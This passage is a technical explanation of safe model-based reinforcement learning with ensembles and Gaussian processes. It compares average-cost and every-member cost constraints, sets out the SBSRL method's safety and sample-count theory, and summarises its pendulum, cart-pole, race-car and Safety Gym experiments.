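|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 16, 18, 20, 42 | 22 | 10.2 | 32.2 | 42 |
| B | 23, 24, 24, 24, 24.5 | 23.9 | 0.5 | 24.4 | 24.5 |

With a budget of 25, a limit on the ensemble's average cost estimate allows both policies, while a limit on every member's estimate allows only B. If A earns more reward, an algorithm that limits the average will choose it. If the fifth member is right, the car will incur a cost of 42 per episode on average until new data correct the other members' estimates.

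The confidence-bound constraint gives the same results as the every-member constraint if k is between about 0.3 and 2.2. With k = 0.2, A has a bound of 24.0 and passes. With k = 3, B has a bound of 25.4 and fails, although no member predicts more than 24.5 for it.

One way to choose k is to assume a normal distribution. *COIN* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2024) does this for a program that decides how far a cloud provider can oversell its computing capacity. It turns a limit on the probability of congestion into a limit on the mean, tightened by a multiple of the standard deviation. For a probability of 5%, the multiple is 1.64. The standard deviation in *COIN* measures random variation in customers' use, which is aleatoric, whereas S measures disagreement among models. The same multiple is justified for S only if the costs under plausible models are roughly normal and S estimates their spread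 well. Policy A's costs give little support to the assumption of normality, because four are close together and one is far above them.

The standard deviation also treats low and high outliers alike. Suppose the members predict costs of 2, 20, 20, 20 and 20. The average is 16.4 and the standard deviation is 7.2, so with k = 2 the bound is 30.8 and the policy fails. If the first member's estimate rises from 2 to 20, the standard deviation drops to zero and the bound falls to 20, so a higher cost estimate has made the policy acceptable. With five members, this can happen whenever k is above 0.5. The every-member constraint avoids the problem because raising one estimate never lowers the largest.

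For an ensemble of five members, a confidence bound with k = 2 is always at least as strict as the every-member constraint. This is because no value in a set of M values can be more than √(M − 1) standard deviations above the set's average, and √(M − 1) is 2 when M = 5. Larger ensembles need a larger k to guarantee this.

### Adding members shrinks the set of permitted policies

Let Π_m be the set of policies whose cost under member m is at most d. The every-member constraint permits only the policies that all these sets have in common:

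Π_every = Π_1 ∩ Π_2 ∩ … ∩ Π_M.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) states the same rule as a limit on the largest cost across the models. This is equivalent because the largest cost is within budget exactly when all of them are. Each model added to the ensemble adds a constraint, which can rule out policies but never admit new ones. The highest reward among the permitted policies therefore stays the same or falls.

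The average cost has no such property. A sixth member that predicts a cost of 10 for policy A lowers A's average to 20, while one that predicts 45 raises it to 25.8, which is above the limit of 25. Every policy in Π_every also satisfies the limit on C̄, because the average of numbers below 25 is below 25. But it may violate a limit on the cost under the average model, as the example with the pillar shows.

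The intersection can be empty if the designer allows only simple policies. In the corridor, turning the wheels slightly to the right helps under the member that predicts a drift to the left, but brings the car to the right wall sooner under the member that predicts a drift to the right. No fixed wheel position is safe under both members. A policy that measures its distance to the walls and steers away from the nearer one can be safe under both if it can steer strongly enough. The every-member constraint tends to favour policies that react to what happens over those that rely on one prediction.

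This argument applies while the existing members stay fixed. When the algorithm retrains them on new data, their predictions may come closer together and the permitted set may grow.

### How the multipliers weight the members

A single Lagrange multiplier on the average cost gives the objective

J_r(π) − λ (C̄ − d).

Each member enters with weight λ/M, whether or not its predicted cost exceeds the budget. With one multiplier per member the objective is

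J_r(π) − Σ_m λ_m (C_m − d), with λ_m ← max(0, λ_m + η (C_m − d)).

Take policy A and a step size η of 0.01. Start with λ = 0.5 in the first design and λ_m = 0.1 for each of the five members in the second, so that the total weight is the same. Hold the policy still for two updates:

| Member | Cost | λ_m at the start | After one update | After two updates | Weight after two updates with a single λ |
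|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 42 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.088 |

The total weight is 0.44 in both designs, but with separate multipliers all of it is on member 5. Suppose that taking a bend wider would reduce the cost under member 5 by 3 and raise it by 1 under each of the others. The average cost would rise by 0.2, so with a single multiplier the change counts as a loss of 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.09. With separate multipliers, it counts as a gain of 0.44 × 3 = 1.32. If the reward is the same, the policy gradient, which is the direction in which the algorithm changes the policy, therefore points towards taking the bend wider with separate multipliers and slightly away from it with a single multiplier.

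As training continues, the multipliers of members that stay under budget fall to zero, and the members at or above the limit determine how much reward the policy must give up for safety. Vignola and colleagues use a simpler version with a fixed penalty in their experiments with Gaussian processes. It adds up each member's excess over a slightly lowered budget, so members below that lowered budget contribute nothing.

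In the 2024 paper by As and colleagues, the cost gradient passes only through the model with the highest cost. This needs no separate multipliers, but which model is worst can change abruptly. In the corridor, one update might steer the car away from the left wall and the next away from the right. Separate multipliers keep some weight on both members between updates, but each can overshoot as a single multiplier does.

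### How often the true cost exceeds every member's

Suppose that somebody fixes a policy before drawing the ensemble, and that the true model and the M members are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability stays the same in whatever order they are listed. Independent draws from the same posterior would satisfy this. The true cost C* is then one of M + 1 costs, and apart from ties each is equally likely to be the largest. Hence

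P(C* > max_m C_m) ≤ 1/(M + 1),

with equality if ties cannot occur. For 5 members this is 17%, for 10 it is 9%, and reaching 5% takes 19 members. A policy that satisfies the every-member constraint can break the budget in reality only if its true cost exceeds every member's, so for a fixed policy the probability of both happening together is also at most 1/(M + 1). If the draws are independent and their distribution is symmetric, by contrast, the true cost exceeds the average of the members with a probability of one half.

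The argument does not require a normal distribution, but the safety margin from limiting the largest member is easy to calculate if the costs are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. On average, the largest of 5 is 1.16σ above the mean, the largest of 10 is 1.54σ above it, and the largest of 100 is 2.51σ above it. Going from 5 members to 10 doubles the computation and adds 0.38σ to the margin.

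These margins can be compared with k in a confidence bound once they are expressed in units of the measured disagreement S, which tends to be smaller than σ in small ensembles. The average margins are then about 1.4S for 5 members and 1.7S for 10. The match is only approximate because the largest of five varies from one ensemble to the next. If the mean and σ were known exactly, a fixed margin of 1.16σ would fail for 12% of draws. The largest of five draws fails 17% of the time because sometimes all five are low.

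Exchangeability is a strong assumption for neural networks. It fails when all members share an error, as with the wet floor, and adding members does not restore it.

### Choosing the policy with the same members

A learning algorithm searches for a policy that is safe according to these particular members' predictions, rather than fixing the policy beforehand. This search changes the probabilities even when exchangeability holds.

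As an extreme example, suppose that each route has a cost of either 20 or 30 in each of the five members and in the true model, with equal probability and independently across routes and models. The budget is 25. For a route chosen in advance, the probability that the true cost exceeds all five members' costs is 1/64, since all five must be 20 and the true cost must be 30. If the algorithm instead searches 100 routes for one that all five members rate at 20, it finds at least one in about 96% of cases. The probability that such a route has a true cost of 30 is 1/2, rather than 1/64, because the members' costs carry no information about the true cost.

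Real models are less independent than this. If they differ only in floor grip, and less grip always means more collisions, the same member has the highest cost for every policy. The true cost then exceeds all the members' costs either for every policy or for none, so the limit of 1/(M + 1) still holds after the search.

Scenario optimisation, which makes decisions that must satisfy a random sample of constraints, covers the cases in between. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) defines the violation probability of a solution as the probability that it breaks a newly drawn constraint. The solution depends on the sample, so its violation probability is random too. The average risk depends on the number of support constraints, which are those whose removal would change the solution.

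*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) obtains the average violation probability from an exchangeability argument, for convex problems in which the solution always has exactly n support constraints. In the car's case, suppose we add the true model to the M members and solve the problem with all M + 1 constraints. Exactly n of these are support constraints, and by symmetry the true model's constraint is one of them with probability n/(M + 1). If it is not, removing it leaves the solution unchanged, so the policy found from the members alone is safe in the true model. If it is, that policy violates the true model's constraint. The average is therefore n/(M + 1).

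The corresponding assumption in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) sets n to the number of adjustable quantities. If the car can adjust only its speed, n = 1 and the risk with five members remains one sixth. With two adjustable quantities the risk is one third, and with six or more the formula gives no useful limit. The theorem does not apply directly to a policy network, which has thousands of weights and a non-convex optimisation problem, but it suggests that five members protect a flexible policy much less than the 17% figure implies.

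A designer could train additional members and use them only to test the finished policy. The search did not use these members, so the original argument applies to them if they and the true model are exchangeable given everything that went into the search. Testing candidates on them until one passes would bring back the selection effect.

In their theory, Vignola and colleagues instead treat the true dynamics as fixed and do not assume that they come from the same distribution as the samples. Their proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the true one everywhere. Suppose that this model's predicted cost is within 2 of the true cost for every policy. If every member's cost must stay below 23, the true cost stays below 25 whichever policy the algorithm chooses. Constraining only the mean would weaken this guarantee, because one accurate member in five has only a fifth of the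 weight in the average. The proof covers Gaussian processes, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that a neural ensemble may not contain a member that is close enough.

### The worst member at every step

The every-member constraint evaluates the policy under one member for a whole episode, then under the next. A stricter calculation takes the worst member anew at every step. If V_t(s) is the predicted cost from state s at step t onwards, it uses

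V_t(s) = c(s, π(s)) + max_m E_m[V_{t+1}(s′)],

where E_m is the expectation when the next state s′ follows member m. Staying with the same member throughout is one of the sequences that this maximum allows. The result is therefore never below the cost under any single member, and never below the largest of them.

Taking the worst member at each step can give a total far above what any single member predicts for the episode. Suppose the car has to drive through two narrow passages. Member 1 predicts a cost of 20 in the first and 2 in the second, and member 2 predicts the reverse. Each predicts 22 for the episode, so the policy satisfies the every-member constraint with a budget of 25. Taking the worst member at each step uses member 1 in the first passage and member 2 in the second, for a total of 40. Neither member predicts a total that high, but member 1 may well be right about the first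 passage and member 2 about the second, in which case 40 is the accurate total.

The theory of robust Markov decision processes studies this choice by imagining an adversary who picks the transition probabilities that are worst for the agent. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes static uncertainty, where the adversary must make the same choice whenever a state and action recur, from dynamic uncertainty, where the adversary may choose again each time. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's 2005 results that the agent's value is never higher under a dynamic adversary than under a static one, and that the two values are equal for stationary policies, which do not change over time, if the adversary can choose separately for each state and action.

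This equality does not make the two calculations for the car equivalent. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the condition of separate choices sa-rectangularity. Under this condition, even a static adversary may combine member 1's prediction for the first passage with member 2's for the second. Taking the ensemble one member at a time does not allow such combinations. Separate choices make computation easier, since an algorithm can work backwards one step at a time with a single value for each state. Under the whole-episode rule, the algorithm has to follow the members separately, which is practical when there are five.

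LAMBDA lies between the two. It simulates a sequence of steps under each sampled model, keeping the same model throughout the sequence, and takes the largest estimate. It repeats this from many starting states, and a different model may give the largest estimate at each. The average of these maxima is at least as high as the largest average under any one model.

When an algorithm takes the worst estimate for each action separately, those estimates can come from different critics, and the result can be more pessimistic than any single critic's. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) studies this for rewards, but the same can happen with costs. Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and one critic estimates their costs as 10 and 30 while the other estimates 30 and 10. Each critic gives an average of 20, but taking the worst estimate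 for each action gives 30. SAC-N, an established algorithm, takes the worst estimate for each action in this way. On RiverSwim, a small test problem, it scored 47 with the smallest dataset, on a scale where the optimal policy scores 100. Keeping each critic's estimates together raised the score to 58. On CartPole with the least data, SAC-N scored 76 and the alternative scored 74, and with plenty of data the difference was small on both tasks. These experiments had no cost budget, so they show how much reward the extra caution can lose but not how many violations it prevents.

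### The case for limiting the average

Limiting the average allows at least as high a predicted reward, because every policy that satisfies the every-member constraint also satisfies the same limit on C̄. If the posterior is accurate, C̄ is the expected cost given what the agent knows. Suppose a manufacturer runs policy A in many halls, and each of the five members is the true model for a fifth of them. The average cost across the halls is 22, lower than the 23.9 of policy B. But in one hall out of five the cost is 42 in episode after episode, and the low cost elsewhere does not help anyone in that hall. Whether the average is the right quantity to limit depends on whether the budget applies to all the halls together or to each one.

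The average is also less sensitive to a member that has trained badly. If nine members predict a cost of 18 and a tenth wrongly predicts 60, the average is 22.2 and the policy passes. Under the every-member constraint, the faulty member alone excludes it. If each network independently has a 2% chance of such a fault, an ensemble of 5 has a 10% chance of containing at least one faulty member, and an ensemble of 20 has a 33% chance. Larger ensembles reduce the chance that the true cost exceeds every member's prediction, but raise the chance that a faulty member excludes good policies. On their small test problems, Chenreddy and Delage found that uncertainty sets covering 90% of the critics' estimates did better than sets covering all of them. They think the smaller sets probably filtered out outlying critics.

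As a compromise, scenario optimisation can let the optimiser discard a few of the sampled constraints. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* bounds the average violation probability. The bound falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of constraints the optimiser may discard. For a fixed policy and 19 exchangeable members, tolerating one member above the budget raises the bound on the risk from 1/20 to 2/20, but a single faulty network can then no longer rule out a policy.

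An overly pessimistic member can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. If member 5 overestimates policy A's cost, the every-member constraint keeps the car off A's route, and the prediction of 42 may persist. As and colleagues (2024) list expanding the safe set as a separate problem from estimating it, and say that expansion generally requires some deliberate exploration. With a mean constraint, the car would try the route and learn its cost, which is acceptable in a simulator. On a real car, member 5's prediction may turn out to be right, and the trial would then incur that high cost. Vignola and colleagues recorded higher costs during training when they limited only the average.

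## SBSRL: one constraint for each sampled model

Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), which Vignola and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, applies the every-member constraint to dynamics models drawn at random from a Gaussian process. They prove that, with a high probability chosen by the designer, every policy the agent tries during training stays within the budget. The proof does not cover a second version, which uses an ensemble of five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and has driven a real remote-controlled car. *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Suttle, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) has a similar name but presents a different method, which samples actions instead of dynamics models.

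### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer specifies a mean function μ, which is the best guess before any data, and a kernel k(z, z′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at inputs z and z′. The values at similar inputs have a high covariance, so an observation at one input also reduces the uncertainty at the other. For the car, an input is a state and an action, and each coordinate of the next state has its own Gaussian process.

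After observations y at the inputs Z, the mean and variance at a new input z are

μ_n(z) = μ(z) + k_n(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − μ(Z)),

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k_n(z).

K contains the covariances among the observed inputs, k_n(z) contains those between z and the observed inputs, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics. Suppose k(z, z) = 1 for every z and σ_w² = 0.01, and the car's speed after one action is 0.5 higher than the prior mean. At a nearby input whose covariance with the observed input is 0.9, the predicted speed rises by 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.01 = 0.45 and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.44. At a distant input whose covariance is 0.1, the prediction rises by 0.05 and the standard deviation stays close to 1. For a fixed kernel, the standard deviation depends only on where the data lie, whereas the disagreement of a neural ensemble also depends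 on how the networks were initialised and trained.

A draw from a Gaussian process is a function with values at infinitely many inputs, so a computer can't store all of them. But a simulation needs only the values at the inputs it reaches. It can draw these one at a time, treating all earlier values as exact observations. If the simulated car returns to the same state and takes the same action, the sample then predicts the same outcome, apart from the noise.

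The true dynamics f* need not be such a draw. The theory assumes that the designer knows a bound B, for each coordinate, on the size and roughness of the difference between f* and μ, as measured by a norm that depends on the kernel. If k(z, z) = 1 everywhere, B = 1 implies that the prior mean is never wrong by more than 1 in any coordinate.

### The optimisation problem in each episode

Before training, SBSRL draws M functions f_1 to f_M from the prior. In episode n it looks for the policy that

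maximises J_r(π, μ_n)

subject to J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every m from 1 to M, and J_s(π, μ_n) ≥ d_σ.

The algorithm therefore evaluates the policy's reward under the mean model, but requires its cost to stay below a slightly reduced budget under every sampled model. J_s is the uncertainty the policy accumulates over an episode, and its lower limit d_σ makes the agent explore. The agent runs the policy for one episode, updates the Gaussian process and solves the problem again. Training ends when no policy satisfies all the constraints. The algorithm then removes the exploration constraint and solves the problem once more to obtain the final policy.

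The samples come from the prior, so some of them soon contradict the data. After each update, SBSRL clips them to a confidence region around the new mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within β_n standard deviations of μ_n at every input and in every episode, where

β_n = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d_x/δ))).

Here d_x is the number of state coordinates, and γ is the largest amount of information that this many observations could provide about the function. With B = 1, γ = 5, d_x = 2 and δ = 0.05, β_n is 5.4. This is larger than the roughly two standard deviations that would give 95% confidence for a single normal prediction, because the region has to hold at all inputs and throughout training.

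Suppose a sample predicts a drift of 3 centimetres per step at some input, the confidence region there runs from −1 to 2 centimetres, and the true drift is 1.8. Clipping changes the sample's prediction to 2, which reduces its error from 1.2 to 0.2. If the true value lies inside the region, clipping never increases a prediction's error. As data accumulate, the region narrows and the clipped samples get closer together, so extreme samples rule out fewer policies.

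Vignola and colleagues point out that the safety proof requires clipping only to the initial bound, |f_m(z) − μ(z)| ≤ B√k(z, z) in each coordinate, but their proof of near-optimality requires the later clipping. An alternative is to draw new samples from the updated Gaussian process in each episode, which would probably require fewer samples. The proof then has to allow for a bad draw in every episode, so the permitted failure probabilities must shrink fast enough that their sum stays below δ.

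### Why one accurate sample is enough

Suppose that one of the samples is within ζ of the true dynamics in every coordinate and at every input. The predicted next states are then at most ζ√d_x apart. Both models add normal noise with standard deviation σ_w, so if this distance is small compared with σ_w, their distributions of the next state overlap almost completely. The difference in expected future cost that arises at one step is at most T C_max × ζ√d_x / σ_w, where T is the number of steps in an episode and C_max is the highest possible cost of a step. Adding this up over T steps gives the amount by which SBSRL tightens the budget:

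Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x T² C_max / σ_w.

If f_close is the accurate sample, then for every policy that satisfies the constraints

J_c(π, f*) ≤ J_c(π, f_close) + Δ_ζ ≤ (d − Δ_ζ) + Δ_ζ = d.

The algorithm constrains all samples because it has no way to identify the accurate one. The others may be badly wrong, which can make the policy more cautious than necessary but not unsafe.

Under the safety theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that satisfies the sampled cost constraints in any episode has a true expected cost of at most the budget d. One δ bounds the probability that the true dynamics fall outside the confidence region, and the other bounds the probability that no sampled model is accurate. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds for the whole training run with probability at least 90%. In the remaining runs, the theorem does not limit how many episodes can exceed the budget.

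The theorem assumes normal noise, a known bound B and a non-empty set of initial policies whose costs stay below d − Δ in every model that B allows, with Δ_ζ smaller than Δ. Clipping keeps every sampled model within the initial bound, so these policies satisfy all the cost constraints in every episode, and only the exploration constraint can make the optimisation problem infeasible.

The tightening grows with the square of the episode length. For an episode of 1,000 steps with C_max = 1, d_x = 4 and an initial policy that is 5 below the budget, ζ must be less than 5 / (2 × 1,000²) = 0.0000025 times the noise's standard deviation. The formula also gives a larger tightening when there is less noise, even though a machine with little noise is easier to predict, because the proof relies on noise to make the two models' predictions overlap. Vignola and colleagues note that the theory could also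 allow sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, if the costs, rewards, dynamics and policies were smooth. The amount of data needed to find a good policy would then grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

### The difference from scenario optimisation

*The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes scenario optimisation as a way to solve convex problems with infinitely many constraints. Its guarantee applies to a new constraint from the same distribution as the samples. If 5% of dynamics drawn from that distribution would violate the budget under the chosen policy, a scenario guarantee of 5% is correct, but the real car may be one of the violating cases in every episode. The SBSRL proof instead bounds the probability that all the samples miss the real car's dynamics.

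The two approaches also need more samples for different reasons. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024), which states the classical bound, requires

N ≥ (2/v)(ln(1/q) + n)

samples for n adjustable quantities, where v is the permitted violation probability and q is the probability that the guarantee fails. With v = q = 0.05, two adjustable quantities require 200 samples, and a policy with 10,000 weights would require about 400,000, even if the problem were convex. The sample count for SBSRL does not depend on the number of policy weights. It depends on how hard the dynamics are to match by chance, and that becomes a problem as the number of state dimensions grows.

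### How many samples the guarantee requires

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, proved the sample-count theorem on which SBSRL relies. Let exp(−φ(ζ)) be the probability that a draw with mean zero stays within ζ of zero at every input. The true dynamics are usually some distance from the prior mean, which makes a close draw less likely. A bound of B on this distance reduces the probability by a factor of at most exp(−½B²). The draws for the d_x coordinates are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and one sample is accurate in all coordinates with probability at least

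p = exp(−d_x(½B² + φ(ζ))).

All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and, for illustration, φ(ζ) = 1, the algorithm needs 59 samples in two state dimensions, where p is exp(−3), or about 5%, and the formula gives 58.7. It needs 1,208 samples in four dimensions, where p is exp(−6), or about 0.25%.

| State dimensions | Probability that one sample is accurate | Samples required |
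|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 12 |
| 2 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 269 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1,208 |
| 7 | 0.0028% | about 109,000 |

Each additional dimension multiplies the number of samples by about 4.5. In two dimensions, lowering δ from 5% to 1% only raises the number from 59 to 91. A worse prior model increases it much more, with 1,208 samples needed in two dimensions when B rises from 1 to 2.

These figures are optimistic because they hold φ(ζ) at 1. At that value, 37% of draws stay within ζ of the prior mean everywhere, so ζ is a very coarse tolerance. A long episode requires a much smaller ζ to keep Δ_ζ below the safety margin. φ(ζ) rises as ζ falls and as the number of inputs d, which includes the action, grows. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice that produces very smooth functions, Prajapat and colleagues bound φ(ζ) above by C(log(1/ζ))^(1+d), where C is a constant. For the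 rougher functions of a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, the bound is C(1/ζ)^(d/ν).

Their examples show how much the number of samples needed depends on the problem. They used a controller that replans at every time step, and they drew samples after fitting the Gaussian process to data, which leaves less uncertainty to cover. For a simulated pendulum with 36 data points, 70 samples were enough for 99.9% confidence. Computing one control step took about 105 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, seven times the step's 15-millisecond duration. For a simulated car in a lane-change test, they compared 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples at 99% confidence. More samples gave a smaller tolerance and a tighter prediction of where the car might go, but beyond a certain number the tolerance hardly improved. Only three functions in the car's model were unknown, and they depended only on the car's heading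 and steering angle, while known physics supplied the rest of the model.

The guarantee is therefore impractical for high-dimensional systems unless known physics leaves only a small part of the dynamics to learn. The quadruped in the Real-World RL suite has 78 observations, so the guarantee would require about 2 × 10⁵¹ samples even with φ(ζ) = 1. The theorem's sample count is sufficient for any dynamics within the assumed bound. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples produced safe policies in practice, but the evidence for safety then comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

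### Exploration as a constraint

An agent that only maximises predicted reward may keep driving a familiar route and never learn about a better one. A common remedy is to add an uncertainty bonus to the reward. SBSRL instead requires the accumulated uncertainty to reach a minimum. The uncertainty at an input z is s_n(z), the length of the vector of standard deviations for all the state coordinates. The accumulated uncertainty, J_s(π, μ_n), is the expected sum of s_n(z) over an episode under the mean model μ_n.

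Suppose the agent can choose between two safe routes. Route 1 has a predicted reward of 100 and an accumulated uncertainty of 3, and route 2 has a reward of 90 and an uncertainty of 8. If the minimum uncertainty is 2, the agent takes route 1, which meets the minimum and has the higher reward. If the minimum is 5, it takes route 2. With a bonus of λ per unit of uncertainty instead, the agent prefers route 2 whenever λ is above 2, even if route 1 is informative enough. If the designer changes the units of reward, λ has to change too, but the minimum does not. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a similar constraint for controllers that replan at each step.

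The constraint also determines when training can stop. For any policy, the difference between its true cost and its cost under a clipped sample is bounded by

|J_c(π, f*) − J_c(π, f_m)| ≤ (2 C_max T β_n / σ_w) J_s(π, μ_n).

SBSRL sets d_σ = εσ_w / (2 G_max T β_n), where G_max is the larger of the highest reward and the highest cost per step, and ε is the error the designer accepts. If no permitted policy reaches this minimum, the bound limits the error in every permitted policy's predicted cost to ε. The same argument limits the error in each policy's predicted reward under the mean model to ε/2. The final policy's predicted reward is at least as high as that of any other permitted policy, so its true reward is at most ε lower, because each of the two predictions can be wrong by up to ε/2.

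The near-optimality theorem turns this into a guarantee with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It also assumes that the prior mean and the kernel change smoothly with the input, and that the maximum information gain grows slowly enough with the amount of data. Training then ends after a finite number of episodes. The bound on that number is proportional to γ³/ε², so halving the accepted error ε multiplies the bound by at least four.

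The final policy comes within ε of the best policy in a restricted set. Each policy in this set has a true cost of at most d − ξ, where ξ > ε + Δ_ζ, and is connected to one of the initial safe policies by a continuous path of policies that also meet this cost limit. For example, suppose a car drives towards a pillar at a fixed speed, and its policy has one parameter, the steering angle. The initial policy passes the pillar on the left. Passing on the right would be faster, but every angle in between leads into the pillar, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the route on the right.

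The theoretical threshold is of little use in practice. With ε = 5, σ_w = 0.01, G_max = 1, β_n = 5.4 and 1,000 steps, the agent would have to continue until its accumulated uncertainty over a whole episode fell below 0.0000046. In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues choose the threshold by hand and keep it fixed. If they set it too high, the constraint soon becomes infeasible and switches off, and the agent then only maximises reward. A very low threshold can lead to a better final policy but takes more episodes.

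### The pendulum and the cart-pole

Vignola and colleagues tested the Gaussian-process version on two simulated tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. In the pendulum task, the cost was the pendulum's angular speed, with a budget of 6, and the agent started without recorded data. In the cart-pole task, the cost was the cart's distance from the centre, with a budget of 1.5, and the agent started with recorded data. They used 30 samples and five random seeds in both tasks.

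SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and reached nearly the best possible reward. A baseline that applied the cost constraint only to the posterior mean of the Gaussian process, which limits the cost under the average model, violated the constraint in both tasks. The experiment supports applying the constraint to each sampled model, but it doesn't test the theorem. With B = φ(ζ) = 1, the guaranteed probability that thirty samples include an accurate one is only 78% in two dimensions and 7% in four.

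The main experiments also used a simpler sampling method, which drew the next state independently from the Gaussian process at each simulated step, without the conditioning that keeps one function consistent over an episode. Like switching between ensemble members at every step, this method can underestimate the cost of a persistent drift. Vignola and colleagues chose it because it is fast and because ActSafe, an earlier safe-exploration algorithm in the comparison, uses it.

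They checked the choice with two variants that follow whole functions. One drew the functions once from the prior, as in the theory, and had no violations in either task. The other drew new functions from the updated Gaussian process in each episode and had a small violation on the cart-pole. Its largest excess averaged 0.025 over the five seeds (standard deviation 0.057), which is consistent with an excess of about 0.13 in one seed and none in the other four. All three methods earned similar rewards, so the simpler sampling did not explain the good results on these tasks.

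A separate pendulum experiment tested exploration. ActSafe first gathers information without considering reward, and Vignola and colleagues tried running this phase for three and five episodes. SBSRL approached the best policy faster than ActSafe did with either length. In the first episode, SBSRL's exploration constraint made little difference because the policy with the highest predicted reward already passed through enough unfamiliar states.

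### Replacing the Gaussian process with five networks

The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data makes the main calculation take eight times as long. With 25,000 observations, the matrix K already has 625 million entries. For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues therefore use an ensemble of five neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. They retrain the ensemble as data arrive and use the disagreement among its members in place of the Gaussian process's standard deviation in the exploration constraint.

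The algorithm simulates the policy under all five members, and its cost critic estimates a separate cumulative cost for each, Q_c(s, a, 1) to Q_c(s, a, 5). Another critic estimates accumulated disagreement in the same way. To combine the constraints with the reward, the algorithm uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the size of the violation to the usual multiplier. In the standard form of this method, a constraint with excess g enters the policy update with weight

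max(0, λ + ρg),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one member predicts a cost of 42 against a budget of 25, with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. An ordinary multiplier would give this excess a weight of 0.1 in the next policy update and then rise gradually. The augmented version gives it a weight of 0.1 + 0.05 × 17 = 0.95 immediately, and the extra weight disappears when the excess does.

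Neither theorem applies to the neural version, which Vignola and colleagues call an empirical heuristic. The sample-count formula assumes independent draws from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and no known number of networks guarantees that one will be accurate everywhere. Without an accurate network, there is no valid Δ_ζ. The confidence region has no proven counterpart for the networks, so low disagreement does not guarantee that the remaining errors in reward and cost are small, and the stopping rule is no longer justified. The theory also treats the reward and cost functions as known, whereas here the critics must learn them.

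A neural network also has no natural equivalent of the known bound B that could be used to certify an initial policy. Vignola and colleagues train the ensemble and the critics on recorded data, with the exploration constraint switched off, before letting the agent act. This gives the agent a reasonable starting model and policy, but the policy's safety has to be tested by experiment.

### The race car

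The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller chose a new action 60 times per second. The car's state has 7 dimensions and its action has 2. Because of delays in the motors and motion-capture cameras, the latest measurement does not fully describe the situation, so the agent received a window of recent measurements and actions, 45 numbers in total.

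The cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the tyres. A budget of 15 allowed light contact but not heavy crashes. Vignola and colleagues first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but suboptimal policy. Starting from this data, the agent learned on the real car for 75 episodes. The team ran the experiment with three random seeds.

SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy while keeping its cost within the budget. The baseline used the same ensemble and recorded data but constrained only the average of the critic's cost estimates for the five members. This differs from the limit in the pendulum and cart-pole tests, which applied to the average model's cost. The baseline had higher costs than SBSRL during training. The two agents differed only in how they combined the five estimates, so SBSRL's constraint on every member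 is a plausible reason for the difference.

The experiment used only three seeds, and the published curves show the mean and standard error, so a serious collision in a single run could be hard to see. The recorded data also helped a great deal, because the agent did not have to learn how the car behaves from scratch. Each episode began from a reset, which Vignola and colleagues name as an obstacle to practical use.

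### Tests in Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite

The simulated tests, which included Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite, covered five tasks: driving to a goal and controlling a race car, a humanoid, a cart-pole and a quadruped. The recorded data came from a suboptimal policy that was not necessarily safe. For each task, Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models on the same dataset, then continued training each with five random seeds, giving 25 runs. Runs with the same starting model are not fully independent, so the 25 results are weaker evidence than results from 25 separate datasets would be.

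In the reported curves, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode on all five tasks. The neural version is based on MBPO, which makes no extra allowance for uncertain costs and violated the constraint on some tasks. The other published method in the comparison was SOOPER, a safe algorithm that uses a trusted starting policy. SBSRL earned more reward than the safe baselines.

This experiment repeated the comparison with a constraint on the average critic under more varied conditions. Both versions achieved similar rewards, and SBSRL satisfied the constraints consistently across all runs. On these tasks, requiring all five estimates to stay within the budget made little difference to the reward. This may not hold when the ensemble members disagree more, for example with less recorded data.

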